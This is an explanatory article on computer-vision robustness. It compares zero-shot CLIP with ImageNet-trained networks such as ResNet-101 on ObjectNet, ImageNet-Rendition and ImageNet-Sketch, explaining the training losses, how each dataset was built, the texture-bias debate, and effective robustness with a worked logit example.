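# Robustness of CLIP-style image classifiers and standard ImageNet models on ObjectNet, ImageNet-Rendition and ImageNet-Sketch

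## How CLIP and standard ImageNet models classify images

An image classifier is a program that labels a picture with one of a list of names, such as "banana" or "school bus". Researchers usually compare classifiers by their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in a thousand classes. A neural network called ResNet-101 classifies 76.2% of ImageNet's held-out photographs correctly, and so does the best of the original CLIP models, which OpenAI published in 2021. On black-and-white sketches of the same thousand classes, ResNet-101's accuracy drops to 25.2% and the CLIP model's to 60.2%.

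*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP and compared it with older networks on seven test sets that differ from ImageNet. The three most relevant here are ImageNet-Sketch, the source of the sketch figures above; ImageNet-Rendition, which contains artworks, toys and other depictions; and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual poses and places. CLIP has a large lead on all three. The cause of that lead is disputed, and the answer depends on details of how each kind of model gets its classes.

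### Training on ImageNet labels

The full ImageNet has about 14 million images, but in this literature the name nearly always means a smaller set made for a yearly competition and unchanged since 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built the smaller set. They chose 1,000 concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms, so that no class contains another. They typed the names into image search engines, in English and several other languages, and paid crowd workers to confirm that each picture showed the named concept. This gave 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so papers tend to report accuracy on the validation set. The labels are fairly clean. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images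 by hand, they found five errors.

The organisers gathered the validation images using the same kinds of query and the same checks as for the training images. A high validation score is therefore evidence that a model can classify new photographs similar to the training images, but it may not do as well on drawings.

A standard ImageNet model is a network that learns from these images and labels alone. The usual example is the ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They designed it because, beyond a certain depth, extra layers made networks worse even on their own training images. In a ResNet, a shortcut adds the input $x$ of a block of layers to the function $F(x)$ that the block computes, so the output is $F(x)+x$. If a block isn't useful, training only has to push $F(x)$ towards zero, and the input passes through almost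 unchanged. Without shortcuts, a 34-layer network made more errors on ImageNet than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%. ResNet-101 has 101 layers.

For the comparison with CLIP, the part to look at is the last layer. Everything before it turns the picture into a vector of features $h$, which is just a list of numbers. The last layer holds one weight vector $w_k$ and one constant $b_k$ for each class $k$, and computes a score

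$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k .$$

A function called softmax turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}} .$$

If the correct class is $y$, the cross-entropy loss for an image is $-\log p_y$. The loss is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9, if the network spreads its probability evenly over the 1,000 classes, and about 0.1 if it gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. Each training step changes the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the average loss over a batch of images. Kaiming He and colleagues used batches of 256 images for up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 passes through the training set, and varied the images with random crops and mirroring.

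In standard ImageNet training, each label is only an index from 1 to 1,000. ImageNet has 120 classes of dog, but the loss doesn't account for their similarity. If the correct class gets the same probability, confusing a beagle with a basset produces the same loss as confusing it with a bus. The network also has no output for anything outside the 1,000 classes.

At test time the answer is the class with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which that answer is correct, so 76.2% on the validation set means about 38,100 images out of 50,000. Random guessing would get 0.1%. (Older papers often quote top-5 accuracy as well, which counts an image as correct if the right class is anywhere among the five highest.)

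### Training on captions

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training. Its training data consists of 400 million images from the web, each paired with its accompanying text instead of a class label. OpenAI searched public sources for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. The queries were words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, common word pairs, the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, and any WordNet concepts not already on the list. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are also WordNet concepts, so the search covered them, but OpenAI did not sort the pairs into those classes.

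OpenAI has kept CLIP's training set private, but Fang, Wortsman and colleagues point out in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP* that it included YFCC-15M, a publicly downloadable set of about 15 million captioned pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Many of the later experiments use this subset.

Two networks learn together. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. One training step goes like this:

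1. Draw $N$ image–caption pairs at random. OpenAI used $N = 32{,}768$.
2. Run the pictures through one encoder and the captions through the other, and scale every output to length 1. Call the image vectors $u_1, \dots, u_N$ and the text vectors $v_1, \dots, v_N$.
3. Compute the similarity $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$ of every picture with every caption. This fills an $N$ by $N$ matrix, with the true pairs on the diagonal.
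4. Adjust both encoders so that the diagonal entries rise relative to the rest of their row and column.

The loss that does this is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first term runs along a row of the matrix and measures how well the model identifies which of the $N$ captions belongs to picture $i$. The second runs down a column and measures how well it identifies which picture belongs to caption $i$. The loss is called symmetric because it covers both directions. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss, and training adjusts it along with the weights.

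Each of the two terms is the cross-entropy loss from the previous section, with the captions (or pictures) in the batch replacing the 1,000 classes. These alternatives change at every step, and there are many of them. With 32,768 pairs, the matrix has over a billion entries. If the batch contains several dogs, a caption about a terrier asleep on a sofa has to match its own picture better than it matches pictures of the other dogs, and the model may need to use the breed or the sofa to tell them apart.

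According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the announcement of the model, OpenAI first tried training a network to predict the text of a picture's caption. Matching pictures to captions proved 4 to 10 times more efficient, as measured by accuracy on ImageNet. Training went through the 400 million pairs 32 times, so the model processed 12.8 billion pictures, counting repeats, compared with roughly 150 million in the ResNet recipe.

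### Zero-shot classification

To turn CLIP into a classifier, a user writes a short text for each class, called a prompt, such as "a photo of a banana", and runs the prompts through the text encoder. CLIP then predicts the class whose prompt vector is most similar to the image's vector. This is called zero-shot classification because training uses no labelled examples from the target dataset.

Suppose there are three classes and $\tau$ is 0.01. The similarities in this table are invented, but the arithmetic is the real one.

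| Prompt | Similarity to a photo of a banana | Probability | Similarity to a sketch of a banana | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a banana" | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| "a photo of a broom" | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| "a photo of a teapot" | 0.22 | 0.006 | 0.19 | 0.005 |

For the photograph, dividing the similarities by $\tau$ gives 27, 25 and 22. Their exponentials are in the ratio 1 : 0.135 : 0.0067, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities. The sketch has a lower similarity to every prompt, as expected, since it isn't a photo. It still counts as correct because top-1 accuracy depends only on which prompt ranks first.

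Zero-shot CLIP and the ResNet both end in a linear classifier that compares an image's features with 1,000 class vectors. The ResNet learns these vectors from labelled ImageNet photographs, while CLIP uses text vectors computed from the class names.

People may still have looked at the target data when building a "zero-shot" classifier. The wording of the prompts affects accuracy, sometimes enough to require trial and error, and Radford and colleagues list their use of large validation sets to tune prompts as a limitation. Choosing a few phrases is a form of fitting, though a much weaker one than adjusting millions of weights to 1.28 million labels.

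CLIP can also be trained on the ImageNet labels, commonly in two ways. A linear probe keeps the image encoder frozen and uses labelled images to fit a new linear classifier to its outputs, learning new $w_k$ and $b_k$ in place of the text vectors. Fine-tuning also continues to train the encoder's weights on the new dataset. The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes that training on one large dataset and then fine-tuning on another is routine. Both procedures are useful for studying robustness because researchers can compare the CLIP model fitted to ImageNet with the same model before fitting.

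### Everything that differs at once

The two models at the start of this section match in ImageNet accuracy and in very little else.

| | Standard ImageNet model | Original CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | about 1.28 million | 400 million |
| Kind of images | pictures collected and checked class by class | pictures from the web that came with text |
| What accompanies an image | one of 1,000 labels | a caption |
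| Loss | cross-entropy over fixed classes | contrastive, over the pairs in a batch |
| Source of the class vectors | a last layer learned from labels | text prompts |
| Architecture | often a ResNet | a ResNet or vision transformer, plus a text encoder |
| Trained on ImageNet's labels | yes | no |

CLIP and standard ImageNet models differ in every row, so the differences are confounded, and a comparison alone cannot show which one makes CLIP more accurate on sketches. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, treat the first five rows as possible causes. They leave out architecture because OpenAI had already studied it. The best CLIP models use a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates every patch to all the others, but OpenAI also trained CLIP models with ResNet encoders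 and found that neither the type of encoder nor its size affected robustness. The last row comes from OpenAI, which suspected that models trained on a benchmark become good at that benchmark in particular.

The differences in the other rows are hard to separate, partly because some of them depend on each other. Labelling the full ImageNet took more than 25,000 workers, by OpenAI's count, and labelling 400 million pictures the same way was impractical. Using existing captions made the larger and more varied collection possible, so an effect credited to the captions may come from the pictures instead.

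The clean experiment would be to train a ResNet with ordinary class labels on CLIP's own images, but outsiders can't do this because the dataset is private, and the images have no class labels in any case. Researchers have instead used smaller public datasets, where they can keep the images fixed and change the supervision, or keep the supervision fixed and change the images. These experiments isolate one factor at a time, but at a fraction of CLIP's scale, which is one reason the cause of CLIP's robustness is still disputed.

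### Natural and synthetic shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the kind of data a model was trained on and the kind it is later used on. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides these shifts into two types. In a synthetic shift, someone alters existing test images by computer, adding noise, blur or artificial fog, or changing pixels to make the model misclassify them. In a natural shift, the images are unmodified and come from a different source. "Natural" describes how an image was made, whatever its subject, so a pencil drawing of a banana counts if a person drew it but not if a program made it from an ImageNet photograph.

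Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. Training methods that helped with noise and blur often did not improve accuracy on ObjectNet. They also found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on naturally shifted images, so they measured effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on those images than its ImageNet accuracy predicts. ResNet-101 and CLIP both score 76.2% on ImageNet, so ImageNet accuracy cannot account for the difference between them on sketches.

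## What the three test sets contain

ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Rendition contain only test images. Researchers train a model on other data and measure its accuracy on these images. All three sets share class names with ImageNet, so a standard ImageNet model can classify the images with its last layer unchanged.

### ObjectNet

Photographs on the web usually show a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs belong. A network can learn to use these patterns as clues. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues tried to remove the clues in *ObjectNet* (2019) by choosing each object's position and surroundings at random.

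They hired workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to photograph things in their own homes. Each worker picked an object they owned from a list of ten. The list described it in one to four words and nearly always without a picture, since a picture might have steered workers towards a typical-looking example. The worker's phone then gave three instructions:

- which room to use (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom)
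- where to hold the camera (above the object, at 45 degrees, or to the side)
- which of 50 rotations to put the object in.

The phone showed workers how to rotate the object by displaying a box turning into the right position, with its faces labelled, such as the front and top of a chair. It then laid the box over the camera view so that workers could line the object up with it, which they did to within about 20 degrees. Every picture has a record of its intended room, viewpoint and rotation.

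The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 pictures, and the researchers discarded almost half. In 23% of the pictures, a worker who didn't have the object had photographed a screen showing one, and models recognise such pictures very easily. Twenty percent came from premises that many workers shared, so the backgrounds were the same. About 10% showed the wrong room, a face or private information. Some pictures had several of these faults. Reviewers were told to keep anything that didn't clearly break the rules, so that the set would not favour pictures that are easy for people. This left 50,000 images, as many as in ImageNet's validation set.

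ObjectNet's classes come from a list of 420 household objects. Barbu and colleagues removed those that were hard to move (beds), dangerous (fire alarms), confusing (armbands), private, alive or too rare (golf clubs). That left 313 classes with about 160 pictures each. Only 113 of the classes are also in ImageNet, so comparisons with ImageNet models use roughly 18,000 of the 50,000 pictures. ObjectNet has no animals, cars or buildings, so a good score on it doesn't show that a model can recognize them.

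ObjectNet's randomisation left some clues to an object's class. Workers held certain objects more often than others, some classes have typical colours, and objects that won't balance on an edge appear in fewer poses. In other ways the pictures are easier than ImageNet's, because the object is usually near the centre with little in front of it.

ObjectNet's terms of use forbid training any model on its images. Each image has a red border one pixel wide, which users must remove before testing. The border should make the images easier to find if they end up in a training set scraped from the web. Workers took the photographs for ObjectNet, so copies were not already online, whereas the images in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Rendition came from the web.

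Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018). On the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. Newer networks did better on both test sets, but the gap stayed about the same. ResNet-152 got 29% of ObjectNet images right. It recognised 60–80% of plungers, safety pins and drills, but fewer than 5% of French presses, pitchers and plates. In a preliminary check with seven people, human accuracy was about 95%.

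The researchers attribute the drop to the random positions and rooms, since ResNet-152's accuracy differed by 15 to 20 points between the best and worst settings of each control. They made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the network's last layer on its pictures of the shared classes. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class, to 45% with 16, and to only 50% with 64. A few examples help much more on most other datasets, so the researchers concluded that the difficulty isn't due to a superficial quirk of the photographs.

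Retraining only the last layer is limited evidence, though, because it doesn't change the network's features. The result shows that features learned from ImageNet fit these pictures poorly, but it doesn't explain why.

### The texture-bias hypothesis

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Rendition grew out of a different concern, that networks recognise objects by their surfaces more than by their outlines. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made the best-known case for it. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters all over an image. ResNets and AlexNet are both CNNs.)

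Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture from pictures. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on line drawings of the edges. They acknowledged that this is weak evidence that networks rely on texture, because the training photographs also included nothing that looks like a line drawing. Low scores on ImageNet-Sketch could likewise come from a reliance on texture or from a lack of training on drawings.

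Their main experiment therefore kept the texture but made it contradict the shape. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks had to assign each image to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 42.9% of AlexNet's and 22.1% of a ResNet-50's.

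ImageNet may encourage this preference for texture. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an outline, still reached 70.0% top-five accuracy on ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. On this Stylized-ImageNet, the small-patch network's top-five accuracy was only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape in 81% of conflicts between shape and texture. Its architecture had not changed, so the preference for texture must come largely from the training images. However, its top-1 accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after normal training.

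*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) criticises the design of the conflict experiment. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covered more area than the shape. The "texture" also often included pieces of outline. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

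Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Smoothing away texture left a ResNet-50 with 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys the overall outline, left 83%. A 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of the object, left 28%, compared with 76% for people. They conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel.

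Their smoothing filter removed only about half of the measured texture, so the network may have used the rest. They acknowledge this limitation, and they note that shuffling adds artificial edges. But both groups found that a conventionally trained ResNet-50 relies heavily on small-scale detail, and a pencil sketch changes that detail whether one calls it texture or local shape.

A CLIP model came closest to people in the same experiment, keeping 76% of its accuracy on the 6 by 6 grid. DeiT, a vision transformer trained without captions, kept nearly as much, at 73%, and a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62%.

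### ImageNet-Sketch

Wang, Ge and colleagues introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019). They wanted networks to use the whole object instead of small patches, and needed a large test set without colour or photographic texture. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, and restricted the results to black and white. They took 100 results per class and deleted by hand those that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class, aiming for 50 images per class to match ImageNet's validation set.

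Some ImageNet-Sketch classes had fewer than 50 usable sketches, so Wang and colleagues added flipped and rotated copies. The copies make the set less varied than its size suggests, and an error on one drawing can count more than once. Another group reused the drawings for ImageNet-Rendition but left out the mirrored duplicates, some completely black images, and the whole "pirate ship" class, which it described as incorrectly collected. These faults lower the highest score a model can reasonably reach, but they are the same for every model, so they are unlikely to explain the large gap between CLIP and ResNet-101.

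In the first tests, AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, classified only 12.04% of the sketches correctly. Wang and colleagues then attached small classifiers to an early layer of the network, each of which predicted the object's class from one small patch. They trained the network to make these classifiers fail while still getting the final answer right. Accuracy rose to 13.06%, or about 500 more sketches out of 50,000. Some of the corrected mistakes, such as taking an Afghan hound for a mop and a stethoscope for a hook, are consistent with AlexNet having relied on local detail.

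Changing the training images had a larger effect. In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) passed training photographs through filters with random weights, which scramble colour and fine texture but preserve larger outlines. Their AlexNet's accuracy on sketches rose from 10.28% to 18.09%, compared with 17.62% for an AlexNet trained on Stylized-ImageNet. Blending the filtered pictures with the originals raised the preference for shape in the conflict test from 48% to 55%, but slightly lowered accuracy on sketches, to 16.91%.

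### ImageNet-Rendition

Standard ImageNet models are trained on few drawings because ImageNet's creators asked annotators for "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", as Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) report in *The Many Faces of Robustness*.

The annotators mostly kept renditions out of ImageNet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions and ran them on ImageNet's training set. They labeled 0.4% of the images as renditions with a strict threshold and 1.2% with a looser one, or roughly 5,000 to 15,000 images. Standard ImageNet models are therefore trained on some renditions, but very few.

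Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-Rendition, usually called ImageNet-R, from the kinds of picture that ImageNet's instructions to annotators excluded. They searched, mainly on Flickr, for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "sculpture", "tattoo" and "toy". Mechanical Turk workers selected the pictures that matched the search terms, such as a cartoon of a lighthouse. Graduate students then checked the labels and removed pictures that fitted more than one class. The test set has 30,000 images in 200 ImageNet classes.

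ImageNet-Rendition covers classes that artists often depict, such as strawberries, and excludes ones like radiators. The classes were also chosen to make mistakes obvious and to avoid distinctions that annotators could not label reliably, such as a cartoon Norwich terrier versus a cartoon Norfolk terrier. Even so, they include 31 dog breeds. More than half of the classes are animals, while ObjectNet has no animals. Both sets include backpacks, bananas and brooms, but a model's scores on the two mostly reflect different objects as well as different kinds of image.

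Mayilvahanan and colleagues classed at least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R as natural rather than as renditions. Their test was whether an image showed fine surface texture, so a detailed photograph of a sculpture might count as natural under their definition and as a rendition under ImageNet-R's own.

ImageNet-Rendition also contains the ImageNet-Sketch drawings for its 200 classes, except the faulty ones. At about 50 sketches per class, these could make up as many as 10,000 of its 30,000 images. Because the two sets share images, a gain on both is weaker confirmation than a gain on two independent sets would be. For example, if a third of ImageNet-Rendition came from ImageNet-Sketch, a model that gained 30 points on those drawings would gain 10 points on ImageNet-Rendition without improving on its other images, such as paintings and toys.

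Hendrycks and colleagues measured error rates on ImageNet-Rendition and on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. A ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of the photographs and 63.9% of the renditions. The 200 classes are relatively easy, since the same model misclassifies 23.9% of photographs across all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Model and training | Error on photographs (%) | Error on renditions (%) |
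|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| ResNet-50 with speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| ResNet-50 with style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8 | 58.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 6.2 | 57.5 |
| ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 6.1 | 47.9 |

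ImageNet-21K is the full ImageNet, with some 21,000 classes. Training on it first gave the network about ten times as many labelled pictures but lowered the error on renditions by only 1.1 points, so adding more photographs of much the same kind evidently helped little. Pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures helped far more, but Instagram has plenty of artwork, which may explain the gain. Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-152, which has the same basic design but roughly twice as many parameters, lowered the error by about five points.

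Most of the other rows involve data augmentation, which alters the training images but keeps their labels. AugMix combines simple operations such as shifting the picture and reducing its number of colour levels. DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, passes each picture through an image-processing network with randomly disturbed internal workings, which distorts the picture but leaves it recognisable. Together the two methods cut the ResNet-50's error by 10.7 points but barely changed its error on photographs.

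Hendrycks and colleagues count this as support for the texture-bias hypothesis, since the successful methods distort texture, while simple speckle noise did little. AugMix and DeepAugment use no artworks but helped about as much as style transfer, which suggests that style transfer doesn't help only by showing the network painted surfaces like those in the test. The results also qualify the finding of Taori and colleagues that methods designed for synthetic shifts rarely help with natural ones, since they can help with renditions. The same methods made almost no difference on another natural shift that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, from North American shopfronts to French ones.

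The best of these networks, trained without captions or a large collection of web images, misclassified nearly half of the renditions. Augmentation and larger networks account for some improvement on ImageNet-Rendition, but they left much for CLIP to improve.

Studies of CLIP often report results on two further sets of photographs, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. Researchers collected ImageNetV2 by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, and models score 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original validation set. ImageNet-A contains photographs that researchers chose because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, which is why the accuracy of that network on it is only 2.2%.

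## How large the gap is and how it is measured

### The scores from 2021

The table below gives top-1 accuracy, in percent, for CLIP and three networks trained on ImageNet's labels. The CLIP model is ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer and the best of the original CLIP models. Its input images are 336 pixels wide, and it splits them into patches 14 pixels wide.

| Model | Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-Rendition | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
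|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet only | 76.2 | 37.7 | 32.6 | 25.2 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | ImageNet and 300 million Google images | 88.3 | 74.7 | 68.5 | 47.6 |
| FixResNeXt-101 | ImageNet and 1 billion Instagram images | 86.4 | 80.0 | 57.8 | 59.1 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 400 million captioned web images | 76.2 | 88.9 | 72.3 | 60.2 |

In its announcement, OpenAI compared the models in the first and last rows because they have the same ImageNet accuracy. CLIP's lead over ResNet-101 is 51.2 percentage points on renditions, 39.7 on ObjectNet and 35.0 on sketches. These differences are too large to be explained by chance variation in the choice of test images. The margin of error on a score is about half a point with 50,000 sketches and under one point with ObjectNet's roughly 18,000 usable pictures.

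The middle rows show the two strongest earlier models in the comparison by Radford and colleagues. Both were trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. Noisy Student is a form of self-training, in which one network labels many unlabelled images and a second network is trained on those labels. The FixResNeXt model was trained first on Instagram images and then on ImageNet.

CLIP's lead over Noisy Student and the Instagram-trained FixResNeXt is much smaller. It beats the better of the two by 8.9 points on renditions, 3.8 on ObjectNet and only 1.1 on sketches. For classifying sketches alone, there was little reason in 2021 to prefer CLIP to FixResNeXt. But Noisy Student is 12.6 points behind CLIP on sketches, and FixResNeXt is 14.5 points behind on ObjectNet. CLIP's higher scores need explaining because its ImageNet accuracy is 10 to 12 points lower than theirs.

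### Why 88.9% on renditions doesn't make them easier than photographs

CLIP chooses among 1,000 classes on ImageNet but only 200 on ImageNet-Rendition, which leaves fewer ways to be wrong. Its higher score on ImageNet-Rendition therefore does not show that it finds paintings and toys easier to recognise than photographs.

Based on the error rates in the previous section, a ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of ImageNet's photographs correctly with all 1,000 classes, and 92.1% when the test is limited to the 200 classes in ImageNet-Rendition. The deeper ResNet-152 gets 93.2% on those 200 classes, so a ResNet-101, whose depth is between the two, probably gets about 92 or 93%. If CLIP does about as well on those photographs, its 88.9% on renditions is a drop of about four points, compared with about 55 points for ResNet-101.

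ObjectNet has the same complication because it shares only 113 classes with ImageNet. ImageNet-Sketch avoids it by including all 1,000 classes in roughly equal numbers. To correct for missing classes, Taori and colleagues recompute each model's ImageNet accuracy on only the classes in the shifted test, then compare that figure, rather than the usual 1,000-class accuracy, with accuracy on the shifted test.

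Small choices in the testing procedure also affect measured accuracy. Barbu and colleagues measured 29% on ObjectNet for ResNet-152, while the table lists 32.6% for the shallower ResNet-101. Taori and colleagues used a beta version of ObjectNet, cropped two pixels from every edge and allowed only the shared classes as answers. Differences of a few points between papers therefore mean little, though a 40-point difference is still meaningful.

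### Effective robustness

Comparing CLIP with a ResNet of the same ImageNet accuracy is fair, but only possible when such a ResNet exists. Researchers also want to compare models whose ImageNet accuracies differ. Ranking those models by their scores on the shifted test doesn't separate robustness from overall accuracy.

Taori and colleagues give an example with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is one point more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two tests, compared with five for A. Standard accuracy is a confounder here, because B may score higher on the shifted test only because it is a better classifier in general.

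Their solution is to ask what a model of a given standard accuracy normally scores on the shifted test. They took 78 standard ImageNet models, from AlexNet to the much later EfficientNets, and plotted each one's accuracy on ImageNet against its accuracy on the shifted test. The points fall close to a line. This gives a baseline curve $\beta(x)$, the expected accuracy on the shifted test for a model with accuracy $x$ on the standard one. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is how far it lies above the curve:

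$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted test. An ordinary model has $\rho$ near zero, however accurate it is. Only standard models go into the fit. If Taori and colleagues had included models with special training or extra data, those models would have pulled the curve towards themselves and hidden part of their own advantage.

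The line is straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy can't go below 0 or above 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages would eventually leave the possible range. Taori and colleagues first convert each accuracy $p$, written as a fraction, into its logit:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds of a correct answer. An accuracy of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The logit stretches the scale near both ends, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. That seems reasonable, since the first change removes half of the remaining errors and the second removes a tenth. The baseline curve is then

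$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x)) = a + b\,\mathrm{logit}(x),$$

with $a$ and $b$ chosen to fit the 78 standard models. The researchers chose the logit mainly because it gave the best fit.

The fit is nearly perfect for ImageNetV2 ($r^2$ = 1.00, rounded to two decimals) and very good for ObjectNet ($r^2$ = 0.95). An $r^2$ of 1 means every point lies exactly on the line. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Rendition follow the same general pattern.

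### A worked example on sketches

ImageNet-Sketch gives the simplest example of the three tests because it needs no adjustment for the number of classes. Taori and colleagues do not report $a$ and $b$, so this example draws a rough line through two standard models instead of 78. The ResNet-101 from the table scores 76.2% on ImageNet and 25.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. AlexNet scores 56.5% on ImageNet in Taori and colleagues' collection and 12.0% on ImageNet-Sketch in tests by Wang and colleagues.

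In logits, ResNet-101 goes from 1.16 on photographs to −1.09 on sketches, and AlexNet from 0.26 to −1.99. The slope is the change on sketches divided by the change on photographs:

$$b = \frac{-1.09 - (-1.99)}{1.16 - 0.26} = \frac{0.90}{0.90} = 1.0 .$$

The intercept is $a = -1.09 - 1.16 = -2.25$. With a slope of one, this means that a standard model's odds of classifying a sketch correctly are about a tenth of its odds on a photograph ($e^{-2.25} \approx 0.105$). For ResNet-101, the odds fall from 3.2 to 1 on photographs to about 0.34 to 1 on sketches.

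To get CLIP's effective robustness:

1. Take the logit of its ImageNet accuracy, 0.762, which is 1.16.
2. Apply the line: $-2.25 + 1.16 = -1.09$.
3. Convert back to an accuracy: $1/(1+e^{1.09})$ is about 0.252, or 25.2%.
4. Subtract this from CLIP's real score: $60.2 - 25.2 = 35.0$ points.

The result equals CLIP's lead over ResNet-101 because the line passes through ResNet-101, which has the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP. The formula is more useful for the other two models because the table has no model with the same ImageNet accuracy as either of them.

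| Model | ImageNet | Expected on sketches | Actual on sketches | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 88.3 | 44.3 | 47.6 | 3.3 |
| FixResNeXt-101 | 86.4 | 40.1 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2 | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |

FixResNeXt and CLIP are almost tied on sketches, but CLIP's effective robustness is nearly twice as high. On this rough line, a standard ImageNet model would need about 93.5% ImageNet accuracy to equal CLIP's score on sketches. Noisy Student does far better on sketches than ResNet-101, but almost all of that gain is expected from its higher ImageNet accuracy.

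The change of scale considerably affects that last result. A straight line through the same two models in plain percentages would predict 33.3% accuracy for Noisy Student, making its effective robustness 14.3 points instead of 3.3.

A line fitted to two models is sensitive to the score of either one. Xu and colleagues got 10.3% on sketches from their own AlexNet, and using that figure instead of 12.0% changes FixResNeXt's effective robustness to about 16 points and Noisy Student's to about −1. CLIP's value doesn't change, because it depends only on ResNet-101 being typical of models with its ImageNet accuracy. Taori and colleagues found this to be true on ImageNetV2, where a ResNet-101 with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet was just 0.08 points above the curve. ResNet-101 may be somewhat less typical on sketches, but an error of a few points would be small compared with CLIP's effective robustness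 of 35 points.

### Relative robustness

A high $\rho$ does not by itself make a model useful. Suppose a new training method lowers a network's ImageNet accuracy a lot and its accuracy on sketches a little. The network now lies above the baseline curve, and it is worse at everything. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness. For a model $f'$ made by applying some method to a model $f$,

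$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

This is just the gain in accuracy on the shifted test. They ask that a worthwhile method have both $\rho$ and $\tau$ above zero.

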